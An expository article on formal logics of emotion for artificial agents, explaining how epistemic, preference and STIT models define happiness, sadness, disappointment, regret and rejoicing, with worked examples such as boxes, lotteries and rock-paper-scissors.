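# Formal models of regret and emotional appraisal for artificial agents

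## What regret is and how a formal model describes it

Regret is displeasure at an outcome that one believes would have been better had one chosen differently. Economists have built theories of regret since the early 1980s because people try to avoid it when they make decisions. Psychologists study how people compare what happened with what might have happened. Computer scientists took up the subject later, seeking ways to make artificial agents reason about human emotions. Their models define sadness, disappointment and regret by exact conditions that a program can check. Some use modal logic, the logic of notions such as "knows" and "can", and others use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

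An example helps to separate these emotions. A host hides a prize in one of two boxes. A woman who wants the prize opens the left box, finds it empty and sees that the prize was in the right one. In a second version, the host gives her the left box without letting her choose, and she again finds it empty and sees the prize in the other. The outcome, her knowledge and her wishes are the same in both versions, but she made a choice only in the first.

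In *Regret and adaptive decision making in young children*, O'Connor, McCormack and colleagues (2015) tested 229 six- and seven-year-olds with pairs of boxes, where the child's box held one token and the other held ten. Some children picked their own box. For the rest, either the child or the experimenter rolled a die to decide. After seeing the ten tokens, 48 of the 76 children who had picked said they felt sadder, a higher proportion than among children who had watched the experimenter roll, as one would expect if the feeling was regret. But children in the dice groups also reported feeling sadder more often than chance would predict, and the researchers suggest that some of them felt a different negative emotion, such as frustration. Children who say they feel sadder may therefore be feeling different emotions, and a model needs more information than whether a child feels good or bad to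 distinguish these emotions.

### Regret and the emotions close to it

Sadness requires the least. The woman can be sad in either version of the story, because she only needs to know that she has no prize and wish she had one. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* counts sadness among the basic emotions, which even a newborn can feel, whereas regret requires the ability to imagine different circumstances.

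Disappointment also involves a comparison, but with what the same choice would have paid in other states of the world. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (1998), in *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions*, illustrate the difference with two gambles whose payoffs depend on which of four equally likely states occurs. Gamble A pays $100, $50, $25 and $0 in the four states, and gamble B pays $0, $100, $50 and $25. Someone who chose A and gets $50 in the second state feels regret, because B would have paid $100. Someone who chose B and gets $25 in the fourth state is disappointed, because B pays more in two of the other three states, but has nothing to regret, because A would have paid nothing.

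The same researchers asked 130 students to recall an event that had caused them intense regret or intense disappointment, and then to imagine undoing it. Those who recalled a regret mostly changed their own actions, while those who recalled a disappointment mostly changed something about the situation. The woman who picked the left box can do either, thinking "if only I had taken the right one" or "if only the prize had been in this one". If the host hands her the box instead, she can only imagine changing the situation, which includes the host's behaviour.

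Guilt, like regret, involves responsibility for a bad result, and people often report the two together. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008), in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, asked 50 people to imagine that they had left their shoes on the bathroom floor at night and that someone had tripped over them and broken a foot. On a scale from 0 to 10, guilt averaged 7.8 when the victim was the participant's mother and 5.3 when it was the participant. Regret averaged 7.2 and 6.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. People therefore feel guilt mainly about harm to others, but they regret harm to themselves as well. If the woman had been choosing a box for her daughter, she might have felt guilt as well as regret.

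Remorse is narrower still. In *Kantian Remorse With and Without Self-Retribution*, a study of Immanuel Kant's moral psychology, Vilhauer reserves the word for the pain of having acted immorally and separates it from regret at having been imprudent. "Guilt", unlike "remorse", does not always refer to a feeling, since a court can find someone guilty who feels nothing. Picking the wrong box is not immoral, so the woman has no cause for remorse.

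Not everyone ties regret to one's own choice. Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, describe free choice and responsibility as the mainstream conditions for regret in psychology, and argue that they are too strict. The philosopher Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, counts as regret any discomfort at how things might have been better. On her account, someone who opens a box and finds £1 may regret not opening the one with £100, but may equally regret that the box held no food. In this broader sense, the woman could regret her empty box in both versions. The logicians and economists who define regret formally have mostly kept to the narrower sense, which involves a choice of one's own.

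These emotions differ in how a person evaluates the situation. Psychologists call this evaluation an appraisal. It compares the situation with the person's goals, beliefs and standards, and an emotion arises from it. According to Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, the basic premise of such theories is that emotions reflect appraisals of the features of the environment that matter for the organism's well-being. Appraisal theories suit formal work because they break an emotion into conditions, and a logician can try to write each condition down. Many logicians have started from the theory of Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, which defines joy, for instance, as being pleased about a desirable event.

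### The parts of a formal model

A formal model begins with a set of possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things could be. Four are enough for the boxes: LL, LR, RL and RR. The first letter is the box the woman gets, and the second is the box that holds the prize. LR is what happens in both versions of the story, since she gets the left box and the prize is in the right one. The sentence "the woman has the prize" is true at LL and RR and false at LR and RL.

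The model represents knowledge with an epistemic relation, meaning one that concerns what an agent knows or believes. The relation pairs the worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. While the lid is closed, the woman cannot tell LR from LL, because in both she has a closed left box in front of her. Once she has seen inside both boxes, she can tell all four worlds apart. Agent *a* knows *p* at a world *w* if *p* is true at every world that *a* cannot tell apart from *w*, including *w* itself. At LR the sentence "the woman's box is empty" is true, but she does not know it while the lid is closed, because it is false at LL and she cannot tell LL from LR. She knows it once the lid is off.

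Logicians write "agent *a* knows *p*" as Kₐ*p*, and call Kₐ a modal operator. A modal operator turns a sentence into a new one whose truth at a world may depend on what is true at other worlds. By contrast, whether "not *p*" is true at LR depends only on whether *p* is true there. Modal operators can also be nested, as in "the host knows that the woman knows that her box is empty". An agent that reasons about other people's feelings needs such sentences all the time.

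The model also has to represent what the agent wants, and there are two common ways to do this. *If You're Happy, Then You Know It* (Azimipour and Naumov, 2021), which presents a logic of happiness and sadness, gives each agent a preference relation between worlds. The relation is a strict partial order, which means that no world is better than itself, that if A is better than B and B is better than C then A is better than C, and that some pairs may be unranked. The woman prefers LL and RR to LR and RL, and the order need not rank the two winning worlds against each other. *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2009) marks some worlds as good for an agent and defines a fact as good for the agent if it is true at every good world. Here the good worlds are LL and RR, and "the woman has the prize" is true at both. A set of good worlds is easier to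 handle but coarser. If one box held $10 and the other $100, an order could rank the two results, while a single set of good worlds would need a cutoff for which results count as good.

A model with only these parts is an evaluative-state model, since it contains knowledge and evaluation but no actions. The two versions of the box story have the same worlds, knowledge and preferences, so an evaluative-state model provably cannot distinguish them.

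The difference appears once the model includes choices. Lorini and Schwarzentruber use STIT logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", in which each agent's options partition the worlds into groups called cells. Two worlds are in the same cell if the agent makes the same choice in both. An agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true throughout the cell of the agent's actual choice, so *p* holds whatever the other agents do. The cells for the boxes are as follows.

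| | She picks the box | The host hands her the box |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's choices | {LL, LR} and {RL, RR} | {LL, LR, RL, RR} |
| The host's choices | {LL, RL} and {LR, RR} | {LL}, {LR}, {RL} and {RR} |

In the first version, the woman chooses which box she gets and the host chooses where the prize is. In the variant, the host chooses both, and the woman has one cell containing every world, so she has no choice. In each version, the two choices together leave exactly one world. Lorini and Schwarzentruber make this a general requirement, and they also require that no agent's choice can take an option away from another agent.

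The partitions let the model represent counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened if something, usually a choice, had been different. These are found by holding one agent's choice fixed and varying the other's. If the woman picked her box and the actual world is LR, the host's choice is {LR, RR}. With that choice held fixed, her other option leads to RR, where she has the prize, so she could have prevented the loss. In the variant, the host's choice is {LR} alone, so she could not have changed the outcome. For disappointment, her own pick, {LL, LR}, is held fixed instead, and the better world is LL, where the host hid the prize in the left box. *Once bitten, twice shy*, a paper on regret and choice switching, likewise describes regret as comparing the outcome with what a different choice would have brought, and disappointment as comparing it with a better result of the same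 choice. A model that specifies which outcomes each agent's choice allows, so that one can compare other choices, is an action-based model.

Definability allows a comparison of the two kinds of model. An operator is definable in a language if some formula of that language is true in exactly the same cases. "*a* considers *p* possible" is definable from knowledge and negation because it means the same as "*a* does not know that not-*p*". One can show that an operator is not definable by finding two models in which every formula of the language has the same truth value at corresponding worlds, but a formula containing the operator has different truth values.

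In world LR, the woman's box is empty and the prize is in the other box, both before and after she lifts the lid. Every sentence that uses only such facts and words like "not" and "and" therefore keeps the same truth value. But "She knows that her box is empty" changes from false to true, so no combination of "not" and "and" can define "knows". Azimipour and Naumov use a more elaborate argument of this type to prove that sadness cannot be defined from happiness, even in a language that also contains knowledge.

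### Why designers of artificial agents want such definitions

Azimipour and Naumov give a practical reason for this precision. Emotions motivate much of what people do, so an artificial agent must be able to reason about them to predict human actions. The children with the boxes are an example. O'Connor and colleagues came back the next day with the same boxes and let each child pay one token to switch. Children who had felt sadder on seeing the ten tokens had about three times the odds of paying for the switch that would win them ten and declining the one that would gain them nothing. The pattern held in the dice groups too. To predict these choices, an agent would have needed to know that the child felt worse, but not whether the feeling was regret or frustration.

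Explaining an emotion uses the same definitions in reverse. *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, a handbook chapter, points out that one can predict people's emotions from how they interpret their circumstances, and their interpretations from their emotions. If the woman says that she regrets choosing the left box, an assistant with a definition of regret can infer that she believes she had a choice and that the other box would have been better. If she says only that she is sad, the assistant can't safely infer either belief.

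Guiraud, Longin and colleagues devised a modal logic of belief, goals, ideals and responsibility to analyse speech acts that express an emotion, such as apologising, thanking and reproaching. The host who handed over the empty box might apologise for it. The same words from an onlooker would be odd, and a program could not determine why unless it could represent who chose the box. *Logical modeling of emotions for Ambient Intelligence* applies modal logic to an intelligent house, and classes regret and guilt as complex emotions because they involve reasoning about one's own responsibility and about what might have been.

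Including actions can make a model harder to compute with. Lorini and Schwarzentruber point out that the full version of STIT logic with groups of agents is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it could be true, and they had to restrict the logic to a fragment before a program could work with it. A designer therefore has reason to ask which emotions they can define from knowledge and evaluation alone, and which require a record of what people did and could have done instead.

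## Happiness and sadness defined by knowledge and preference

Azimipour and Naumov build their logic of happiness and sadness on evaluative-state models. They leave out actions, which they say seem essential for regret but less important for rejoicing and disappointment. Their two emotions are joy, as Ortony, Clore and Collins define it, and its opposite, distress. They contrast this with John-Jules Meyer's proposal that an agent is happy when it observes that it is achieving its subgoals. Someone who receives an unexpected gift feels joy but is not happy in Meyer's sense, because the gift was never one of their goals.

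### The three conditions

Agent *a* is happy about *p* at a world, written Hₐ*p*, if three conditions hold:

1. **Knowledge.** *a* knows *p*.
2. **Preference.** *a* prefers every world where *p* is true to every world where *p* is false.
3. **Non-triviality.** *p* is false in at least one world of the model.

Sadness, written Sₐ*p*, has the same knowledge and non-triviality conditions as happiness, but *a* prefers every world where *p* is false to every world where *p* is true. The non-triviality condition excludes truths such as 2 + 2 = 4, which hold in every world. Without it, the preference condition would hold automatically for these truths, because there are no worlds where they are false, and everyone would be both happy and sad that 2 + 2 = 4.

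The woman with the empty box meets all three conditions for sadness once the lid is off. She knows her box is empty, she prefers both worlds where it is full to both worlds where it is empty, and in some worlds it is not empty. While the lid is closed, she does not know the box is empty, so she is not yet sad.

### Happiness about another person's happiness

In a two-person example from Azimipour and Naumov, Sanaz may send Pavel a gift, and if it arrives, he sends back a thank-you card. Either the gift or the card can get lost in the mail, and the two have no other contact. This gives four worlds.

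Pavel cannot tell the world where Sanaz sends nothing from the world where the gift goes missing, because he receives nothing in either. If the gift arrives, he never learns whether his card reached her. Sanaz cannot tell a missing gift from a missing card, because in both cases she has sent the gift and heard nothing back. Both prefer the worlds where Pavel has the gift, and both would rather that Sanaz sent nothing than that the gift went missing. What they know and prefer determines how they feel about whether Pavel has the gift.

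| World | Pavel | Sanaz |
|---|---|---|
| Gift and card both arrive | happy | happy |
| Gift arrives, card goes missing | happy | neither |
| Gift goes missing | sad | neither |
| Sanaz sends no gift | sad | sad |

Sanaz is happy only if the card comes, because otherwise she does not know that Pavel has the gift. She is sad only if she sent nothing, because that is the only world in which she knows that he has no gift. She could have sent a gift, but the model cannot represent this.

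"Pavel is happy that he has the gift" is true or false at each world, so someone else can be happy about it. It is true at exactly the worlds where Pavel has the gift, so Sanaz is happy that he is happy if and only if the card arrives. Pavel is never happy that she is happy, because even when the card has arrived, he cannot rule out that it went missing, in which case she would not be happy. He also never knows that she is sad, because when he has received nothing, he cannot tell whether she sent anything.

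If two sentences are true at exactly the same worlds, an agent who is happy about one is happy about the other. The model therefore cannot represent the difference between Sanaz caring about Pavel's pleasure and her caring only that the parcel gets through. To represent it, a designer would have to add a world in which Pavel has the gift but isn't happy about it, for instance because he has not yet found it on his doorstep.

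### The favourite outcome

In another example, Sanaz and Pavel independently choose a restaurant. Sanaz, who is Iranian, wants to try Russian food, while Pavel would rather eat Iranian food, but neither wants to eat alone. Their payoffs follow, with Sanaz's first.

| | Pavel goes to the Iranian restaurant | Pavel goes to the Russian restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanaz goes to the Iranian restaurant** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
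| **Sanaz goes to the Russian restaurant** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The four cells are the worlds. Both people have already arrived, so each of them knows which world they are in.

Suppose that Sanaz and Pavel are both in the Russian restaurant, which is Sanaz's favourite outcome. She is happy that they are in the same restaurant and that they are both in the Russian one. But she is not happy that she is in the Russian restaurant. That sentence is also true if she is there alone and gets 0, and it is false if both are in the Iranian restaurant and she gets 1, so the preference condition would require her to prefer 0 to 1. Pavel is happy that they are together, but not that they are both in the Russian restaurant, since he would get 3 if they were both in the Iranian one. If they end up in different restaurants, both are sad about it, and Pavel is also sad that Sanaz is sad.

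The preference condition explains all of these results. Someone can be happy about a fact only if every world where it holds is better than every world where it doesn't. Sanaz's possible payoffs are 0, 1 and 3, so only two facts meet this condition. "We are in the same restaurant" separates 1 and 3 from 0, and "we are both in the Russian restaurant" separates 3 from 0 and 1. Any other fact holds in some world that is no better than one where it fails. If Sanaz says "I'm so glad I came to the Russian place", a program that uses this definition has to interpret her as meaning that they both came. The woman with the empty left box is neither happy nor sad that the prize is in the right one, because that would have been good news if she had been holding the right box.

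Azimipour and Naumov also define degrees of happiness, adapting an earlier logic of desire by Jérôme Lang, Leendert van der Torre and Emil Weydert. They replace the preference relation with a utility function, which gives each world a number. An agent is happy about *p* to degree *d* if the knowledge and non-triviality conditions hold and every world where *p* is true has a utility at least *d* higher than every world where *p* is false. Sanaz is happy to degree 1 that they are in the same restaurant and to degree 2 that they are both in the Russian one, because her payoff there is 3 and her next best payoff is 1.

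The largest possible degree is thus the gap between the worst world where *p* is true and the best world where it is false. It does not depend on how good the actual world is. Sanaz is happy to degree 1 about being with Pavel whether they are in the Iranian restaurant, where she gets 1, or the Russian one, where she gets 3. Because the definition allows a degree of zero, someone who is indifferent between all worlds is, oddly, both happy and sad to degree zero about every non-trivial fact she knows.

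### The axioms

Azimipour and Naumov point out that earlier formal definitions of happiness and sadness listed properties but lacked a complete set of axioms. They provide one and prove that a statement follows from the axioms exactly when it is true in every model. Some of the axioms are standard ones for "knows" and "is true in every world", and most of those for emotions are simple.

| Axiom | Content |
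|---|---|
| Truth | If *a* is happy or sad about *p*, then *p* is true. |
| Emotional introspection | If *a* is happy or sad about *p*, then *a* knows it. |
| Emotional consistency | Nobody is both happy and sad about the same fact. |
| Counterfactual | If *a* is happy or sad about *p*, then *p* is false in some world. |
| Substitution | If *p* and *q* are true at the same worlds, *a* has the same emotions about both. |
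| Emotional predictability | If in some world *a* is happy about *p* or sad about not-*p*, then *a* is happy about *p* wherever *a* knows *p*. The same holds with "happy" and "sad" exchanged. |

The truth axiom excludes happiness about false news. In this logic, a man who wrongly believes that he has won a prize is not happy about it, however pleased he feels. Azimipour and Naumov suggest belief-based emotions as a next step. Truth and introspection together imply that anyone who is happy about *p* knows *p*. The paper's title, *If You're Happy, Then You Know It*, fits both this result and the introspection axiom. Predictability holds because only the knowledge condition depends on which world the agent is in. The preference and non-triviality conditions concern the whole model, so if they hold at one world, they hold at every world.

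The remaining axioms, which are less obvious, concern the coherence of potential emotions. If an agent can be happy about *p* in some world and about *q* in some world, then either *p* implies *q* at every world or *q* implies *p* at every world. For example, Sanaz can be happy that they are both in the Russian restaurant and that they are in the same restaurant, and the first implies the second.

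An apparent counterexample to the axiom is a student who is happy about a good grade in maths and happy about a good grade in French, although neither implies the other. Azimipour and Naumov reply by setting the student's satisfaction level equal to the number of good grades. A good grade in maths alone and a good grade in French alone both give 1, so the student does not prefer every world with a good maths grade to every world without one. The student is happy to have at least one good grade, and happy to have two when that is the case, but is not happy about the maths grade as such. This preserves the axiom but contradicts what most people would say about the student.

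Another coherence axiom covers opposite emotions. If an agent can be happy about *p* and sad about *q*, then either *p* implies not-*q* everywhere or not-*q* implies *p* everywhere. This formula allows *p* and *q* to be true together, although Azimipour and Naumov explain it in their 2021 preprint as meaning that they never are. For example, an athlete who ranks gold above silver and silver above no medal wins silver. She is happy that she has a medal and sad that she did not win gold. Both facts are true, and the axiom still holds because winning gold implies having a medal. The logic can therefore represent mixed feelings about one result, provided that they concern different facts.

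Coherence also matters for the proof that the axioms are complete. The proof constructs a preference relation from a set of sentences about emotions. It collects the facts the agent could be happy about and the negations of those it could be sad about. The coherence axioms guarantee that, of any two of these facts, one implies the other, so they form a chain. World A then counts as better than world B if some fact in the chain is true at A and false at B. Without the chain, this relation might rank A above B and B above a third world C, but not A above C.

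All of this assumes that an agent's preferences are the same in every world. Everyone therefore knows everyone else's preferences, and Sanaz cannot wonder whether Pavel likes gifts. Azimipour and Naumov also describe a more general model in which an agent's preferences vary from world to world, so other people, or even the agent itself, may not know them. The axioms of introspection, coherence and predictability fail in this model, and Azimipour and Naumov do not expect their completeness proof to carry over to the remaining axioms. The more general model suits an artificial agent that deals with strangers, but the agent can infer less from it.

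### Why neither emotion can be defined from the other

Azimipour and Naumov prove that the happiness and sadness operators are both necessary, even though sadness looks like the reverse of happiness. Their proof uses two models, here called A and B, each with one agent and three worlds, 1, 2 and 3. In both models, *p* is true at worlds 1 and 3 and false at world 2, and the agent cannot tell world 2 from world 3. In model A, she prefers world 2 to each of the others and does not rank 1 against 3. In model B, she has no preferences.

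At world 1 of model A, the agent is sad about *p*. She knows *p*, because she can tell world 1 from the others, and she prefers the only world where *p* is false to both worlds where it is true. At world 1 of model B she is not sad, because she has no preferences.

She is never happy about anything in either model. This is immediate for model B. In model A, a fact that makes her happy must be true at her current world and false at some worse world. Only world 2 is better than some other world, so she could be happy only there. At world 2, however, she cannot rule out world 3, so any fact she knows there is true at both. By the non-triviality condition, a fact that makes her happy must then be false at world 1. The preference condition therefore requires her to prefer world 3 to world 1, which she does not.

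Every sentence of the form "she is happy that..." is therefore false at every world of both models. The models differ only in preferences, and the other parts of the language, such as "not", "knows" and "in every world", do not depend on preferences. So a formula that does not mention sadness has the same truth value at world 1 of models A and B. Since the agent is sad in one and not in the other, no such formula can define sadness.

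Happiness cannot be defined from sadness either, because the two are dual. If one reverses every preference in a model and exchanges "happy" and "sad" in a sentence, the sentence's truth value stays the same. For example, if Pavel hated receiving gifts as much as he now likes it, he would be sad in exactly the worlds where he is now happy. If some formula defined happiness from sadness, exchanging the two words in it would therefore give a definition of sadness from happiness, which is impossible.

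The proof depends on the agent's ignorance. When an agent can tell all worlds apart, as in the restaurant example, she is sad about *p* exactly when *p* is true and she is happy about not-*p* in some world, because both emotions then depend on the same ranking. This definition of sadness fails in model A because the agent never knows that *p* is false. The only world where *p* is false is world 2, which she cannot tell from world 3. An artificial agent that tracks only what would make people happy can thus miss cases of sadness, but only if those people have incomplete information.

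### The burning house

The preference condition compares every world where *p* is true with every world where *p* is false, however unlikely some of them are. This causes no problem in Azimipour and Naumov's lottery example. Sanaz, Pavel and Omar Khayyám hold one ticket each, and exactly one ticket wins, so there are three worlds, one for each winner. Each player has seen only their own ticket and cares only about whether they win.

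If Sanaz wins, she is happy that she won, Pavel is sad that he lost, and she knows that he is sad. Pavel doesn't know that she is happy, because for all he knows Omar has won. She is not happy that Pavel lost, since Pavel also loses if Omar wins, and she does not prefer a win by Omar to a win by Pavel.

If we add a fourth world, in which Sanaz wins but her house burns down, and she ranks it below losing with the house intact, she no longer prefers every world where she wins to every world where she loses. She is therefore not happy about winning in any world, even the original one where she knows that she has won and that her house is standing. Her knowledge there and her ranking of the three original worlds are the same as before, and the only change is a new possibility that she knows to be false.

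She can still be happy that she won and her house is standing, because this is true only at her favourite world. But if we add a world in which she wins, keeps the house and falls gravely ill, she is no longer happy that she won and her house is standing, and the sentence must also mention her health. The more misfortunes a model contains, the longer a sentence must be to describe something she is happy about. Likewise, if we add a world in which Pavel loses the lottery and inherits a larger fortune, he is no longer sad that he lost.

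Azimipour and Naumov's examples avoid the problem because their worlds differ only in ways that matter to the story. A designer can do the same, but the results then depend on which worlds the designer includes, and the logic has no rule for choosing them. Azimipour and Naumov's alternative version, which marks worlds as good instead of ranking them, would still count Sanaz as happy to have won if her original winning world were the only good one.

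Comparing every case with every other is a deliberate choice in this line of work. Jiang and Naumov (2024), in *A logic of higher-order preferences*, apply the same condition to liking people. On their definition, someone likes philosophers if she prefers every philosopher to everyone who is not a philosopher. If she ranks even one philosopher below one plumber, she does not count as liking philosophers. They state that they do not use the *ceteris paribus* principle, which compares cases with all else equal, and note that other logicians define strong belief and strong desire much as they define liking. They also consider a conditional kind of liking that partly captures this principle, and prove that it cannot be defined from the plain kind. A similar repair for happiness would probably need a new operator as well.

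### Comparing only the worlds an agent cannot tell apart

Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023), in *An epistemic logic of preferences*, raise the same difficulty for the logician Sören Halldén's 1957 definition of "better". A man who prefers buying a cantaloupe to buying apples does not prefer having a cantaloupe and incurable cancer to having apples and no cancer. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright responded in 1963 with the *ceteris paribus* (all else being equal) principle, under which we would compare Sanaz's win only with losses in which her house is also standing.

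Naumov and Ovchinnikova object that the principle depends on which other things must be equal. Von Wright required the worlds to agree on every other basic sentence of the language. If the language has too few sentences, it may fail to separate worlds that one should not compare, and if it has too many, the comparisons become strange. For example, if one of the sentences is "the receipt shows a cantaloupe", one must compare buying a cantaloupe with buying apples and tricking the register into charging for a cantaloupe. In the lottery, keeping Sanaz's bank balance equal would mean comparing a win with a loss in which she got the same money in some other way.

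One proposal is to hold fixed whatever the agent knows. An agent prefers *p* to *q* at a world if, among the worlds the agent cannot tell apart from it, the agent prefers every world where *p* is true to every world where *q* is true. In the proposal's example, Alex is going to buy fruit. He ranks the options, from best to worst, as cantaloupe on sale, apples on sale, bananas on sale, apples at the regular price, bananas at the regular price and cantaloupe at the regular price.

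Outside the shop, Alex knows none of the prices and has no preference between the fruits. When he sees that cantaloupes are at the regular price, he prefers both apples and bananas to a cantaloupe, but he still has no preference between apples and bananas. When he finds that apples are on sale, he prefers them to bananas, whatever bananas cost. His preferences change only because he learns the prices, while his ranking of the worlds stays the same.

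Restricting the comparison to worlds the agent considers possible would exclude the burning house if Sanaz knows that her house is standing, but the definition of happiness fails if this restriction is simply added to it. The knowledge condition requires *p* to be true at every world that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. That leaves no worlds where *p* is false, so the preference condition has nothing to compare and holds automatically. The reversed condition for sadness holds for the same reason. Sanaz would be both happy and sad that she won, and likewise about everything else she knows that is not true in every world.

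Naumov and Ovchinnikova accept this consequence for preferences. In an example they call more controversial, Alex learns that he has a terminal disease. On their definition, he then prefers dying to staying alive, because no world in which he lives remains to compare. They also show that knowledge can be defined this way: an agent knows *p* exactly when the agent prefers not-*p* to not-*p*. Since no world is better than itself, this can hold only when no not-*p* world remains. The consequence is harder to accept for emotions, because a person who is sad about a known loss is comparing it with worlds she knows are not actual, and this definition excludes those worlds.

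Their treatment of Alex suggests a better repair. They describe his shopping trip with three models, one for each stage of his knowledge, with the same worlds and the same ranking. One could similarly count Sanaz as happy about winning if she knows that she won and if, just before she looked at her ticket, she preferred winning to losing in their sense. At that moment she already knew that her house was standing, which ruled out the world with the fire, so she preferred winning.

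This gives the right answer for the lottery, but it makes her happiness depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose she hears of a fire in her street and looks at her ticket before she knows whose house it was. When she learns she has won, it is still possible that her own house burned, so she does not count as happy about winning, even after she gets home and finds it intact. The repair also requires a moment before the agent knew the fact. If Sanaz has always known that she has a sister, there is no such moment, so the definition does not determine whether she is happy about it.

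## Regret defined by what the agent could have prevented

A model without actions cannot represent the fact that Sanaz could have sent Pavel a gift. Lorini and Schwarzentruber designed their logic for emotions that depend on such facts. Their 2009 paper defines regret and its positive counterpart, rejoicing, which is pleasure at an outcome that the agent would have prevented by choosing differently. Both definitions use the statement that an agent could have prevented what happened, so the logic has to represent what agents and groups choose.

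### Choices of agents and groups

Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu set out STIT logic using branching time. In their models, many possible histories run through each moment, and an agent's choice narrows down which of them can still come about. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved that exactly the same formulas without time are satisfiable in simpler models, each consisting of a set of worlds with one partition per agent. Lorini and Schwarzentruber use these simpler models.

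An action in such a model is only a cell of worlds, so the logic cannot distinguish two ways of acting that lead to exactly the same worlds. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) accordingly places STIT among the theories that identify an action with its result.

Since no agent's choice can take an option away from another agent, any combination of the agents' cells must have a world in common. This limits how a designer may describe options. If two guests both want the last slice of cake, "take the slice" cannot be an option for each, because there is no world in which both take it, but "reach for the slice" can. All choices together must also leave exactly one world. This requirement still allows for chance because, as Schwarzentruber and Semmling (2014) point out in *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, one can add an extra agent whose choice settles whatever the others leave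 open. For the children who rolled a die, that agent would be the die.

John Horty extended STIT from single agents to groups. A group's choice is the set of worlds that lie in every member's chosen cell, and [J]*p*, read "J sees to it that *p*", is true if *p* holds in all of those worlds. Together, everyone's choices leave only the actual world, so [everyone]*p* means the same as *p*. The empty group makes no choice, which leaves every possible world open, so [∅]*p* means that *p* is necessary.

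Lorini and Schwarzentruber illustrate this with a plant that two agents look after. Each can water it or do nothing. The plant dies of thirst if neither waters it and of too much water if both do.

| | Agent 2 waters | Agent 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waters** | plant dies | plant lives |
| **Agent 1 does nothing** | plant lives | plant dies |

Neither agent alone can ensure that the plant lives, because the other can always prevent it, but the two together can. If agent 1 waters and agent 2 does nothing, the group sees to it that the plant lives, although neither member does.

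### What an agent could have prevented

A group J could have prevented *p* if this formula is true:

*p* ∧ ¬[everyone but J]*p*

A group of agents J could have prevented a fact *p* if *p* holds and the choices of everyone outside J do not guarantee it. Given those choices, the members of J could have acted in a way that made *p* false. For a single agent, J has one member.

Suppose both agents water the plant and it dies. The plant would have lived if agent 1 had done nothing, so agent 2's watering does not guarantee its death, and agent 1 could have prevented it. The same reasoning shows that agent 2 could have prevented it too. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, read the same formula as a basic notion of responsibility.

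Being able to prevent the death is a weaker power than being able to ensure that the plant lives, which neither agent can do. Ensuring an outcome requires an option that works whatever the others do, while having been able to prevent one requires only an option that would have worked against what the others actually did. Either agent could have saved the plant by not watering it, but if neither had watered it, it would have died of thirst.

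Lorini and Schwarzentruber note that two logics for multi-agent systems, Coalition Logic and Alternating-time Temporal Logic, cannot express this formula. Those logics describe what a group can bring about. Herzig and Schwarzentruber explain that each logic's operator combines "it is possible that", "the group sees to it that" and "at the next moment". Expressing "could have prevented" requires the second on its own, because whether an agent could have prevented something depends on what the others are in fact doing.

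If a group could have prevented *p*, any larger group that includes it could also have prevented *p*, because fewer people are left whose choices might guarantee *p*. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's 2009 paper also lists two rules for "or" and "and" that are not valid as stated. According to one, an agent could have prevented "*p* or *q*" exactly when it could have prevented *p* or could have prevented *q*. But the woman who picked the left box could have prevented having the left box, but not having the left box or the right one.

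Under the other rule, anyone who could have prevented "*p* and *q*" could have prevented each of them. The woman could have prevented having the left box while the prize was in the right one, but she could not have prevented the prize from being in the right one, since the host put it there. In both cases, it follows only that if she could have prevented the combined fact, she could have prevented at least one of its parts. A program that used the printed rules would credit her with control over the host's choice.

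### Regret and rejoicing

The remaining ingredient is what the agent wants. Lorini and Schwarzentruber call a fact desirable for an agent if the agent knows that it is good, that is, true at all of the agent's good worlds. They can then define both emotions:

- Agent *i* **regrets** *p* if not-*p* is desirable for *i* and *i* knows that *i* could have prevented *p*.
- Agent *i* **rejoices** at *p* if *p* is desirable for *i* and *i* knows that *i* could have prevented *p*.

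In symbols, regret is Kᵢ[∅](goodᵢ → ¬*p*) ∧ Kᵢ(*p* ∧ ¬[everyone but *i*]*p*), where goodᵢ is true at exactly the good worlds of *i*.

The woman who picked the left box regrets that it is empty. Her box is full in both of her good worlds, and once both boxes are open she knows that she could have prevented the loss. The woman who was handed the box could not have prevented it, so on this definition she has no regret.

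Lorini and Schwarzentruber analyze a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a draw counts as a loss for both players. The nine combinations of moves are the worlds, and a player's good worlds are those in which that player wins. Suppose player 1 plays rock and player 2 plays paper. Player 1 knows that scissors would have won, so she regrets losing. Player 2 knows that rock or scissors would have prevented the win, so he rejoices. Every move has exactly one reply that beats it, so once the hands are visible, each player always feels either regret or rejoicing, and after a draw both players feel regret.

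Under this definition, player 1 regrets that she lost but not that she played rock. To regret playing rock, she would have to avoid playing it in all her good worlds, and in one of them she beats scissors with rock. For the same reason, the woman regrets her empty box but not her choice of the left one. People usually say instead that they regret what they did, so a program using this definition has to treat "I regret playing rock" as shorthand for "I regret losing, and I could have prevented it by not playing rock".

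An agent that regrets a fact knows that fact. If *i* regrets *p*, then *i* knows that *i* could have prevented *p*. Since "could have prevented *p*" includes the claim that *p* is true, *i* knows *p*.

An agent who feels regret knows that it does. Both halves of the definition begin with "*i* knows that", and in this logic an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. So *i* knows that each half holds, and therefore that both do. An agent who does not feel regret knows that too. At least one half of the definition must then be false, so there is something *i* does not know, and in this logic an agent who does not know something knows that it doesn't. The same argument applies to rejoicing.

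These results make the agent a better judge of its own emotions than people are. They also exclude regret based on a mistake. A man who misses his train might believe that he would have caught it if he had left earlier, although the railway had cancelled it. Under the definition he has no regret, because he could not have prevented missing the train and so cannot know that he could have. Regret in the usual sense requires only that he believes another choice would have been better. The definition could use belief instead of knowledge, but the agent could then regret things that never happened.

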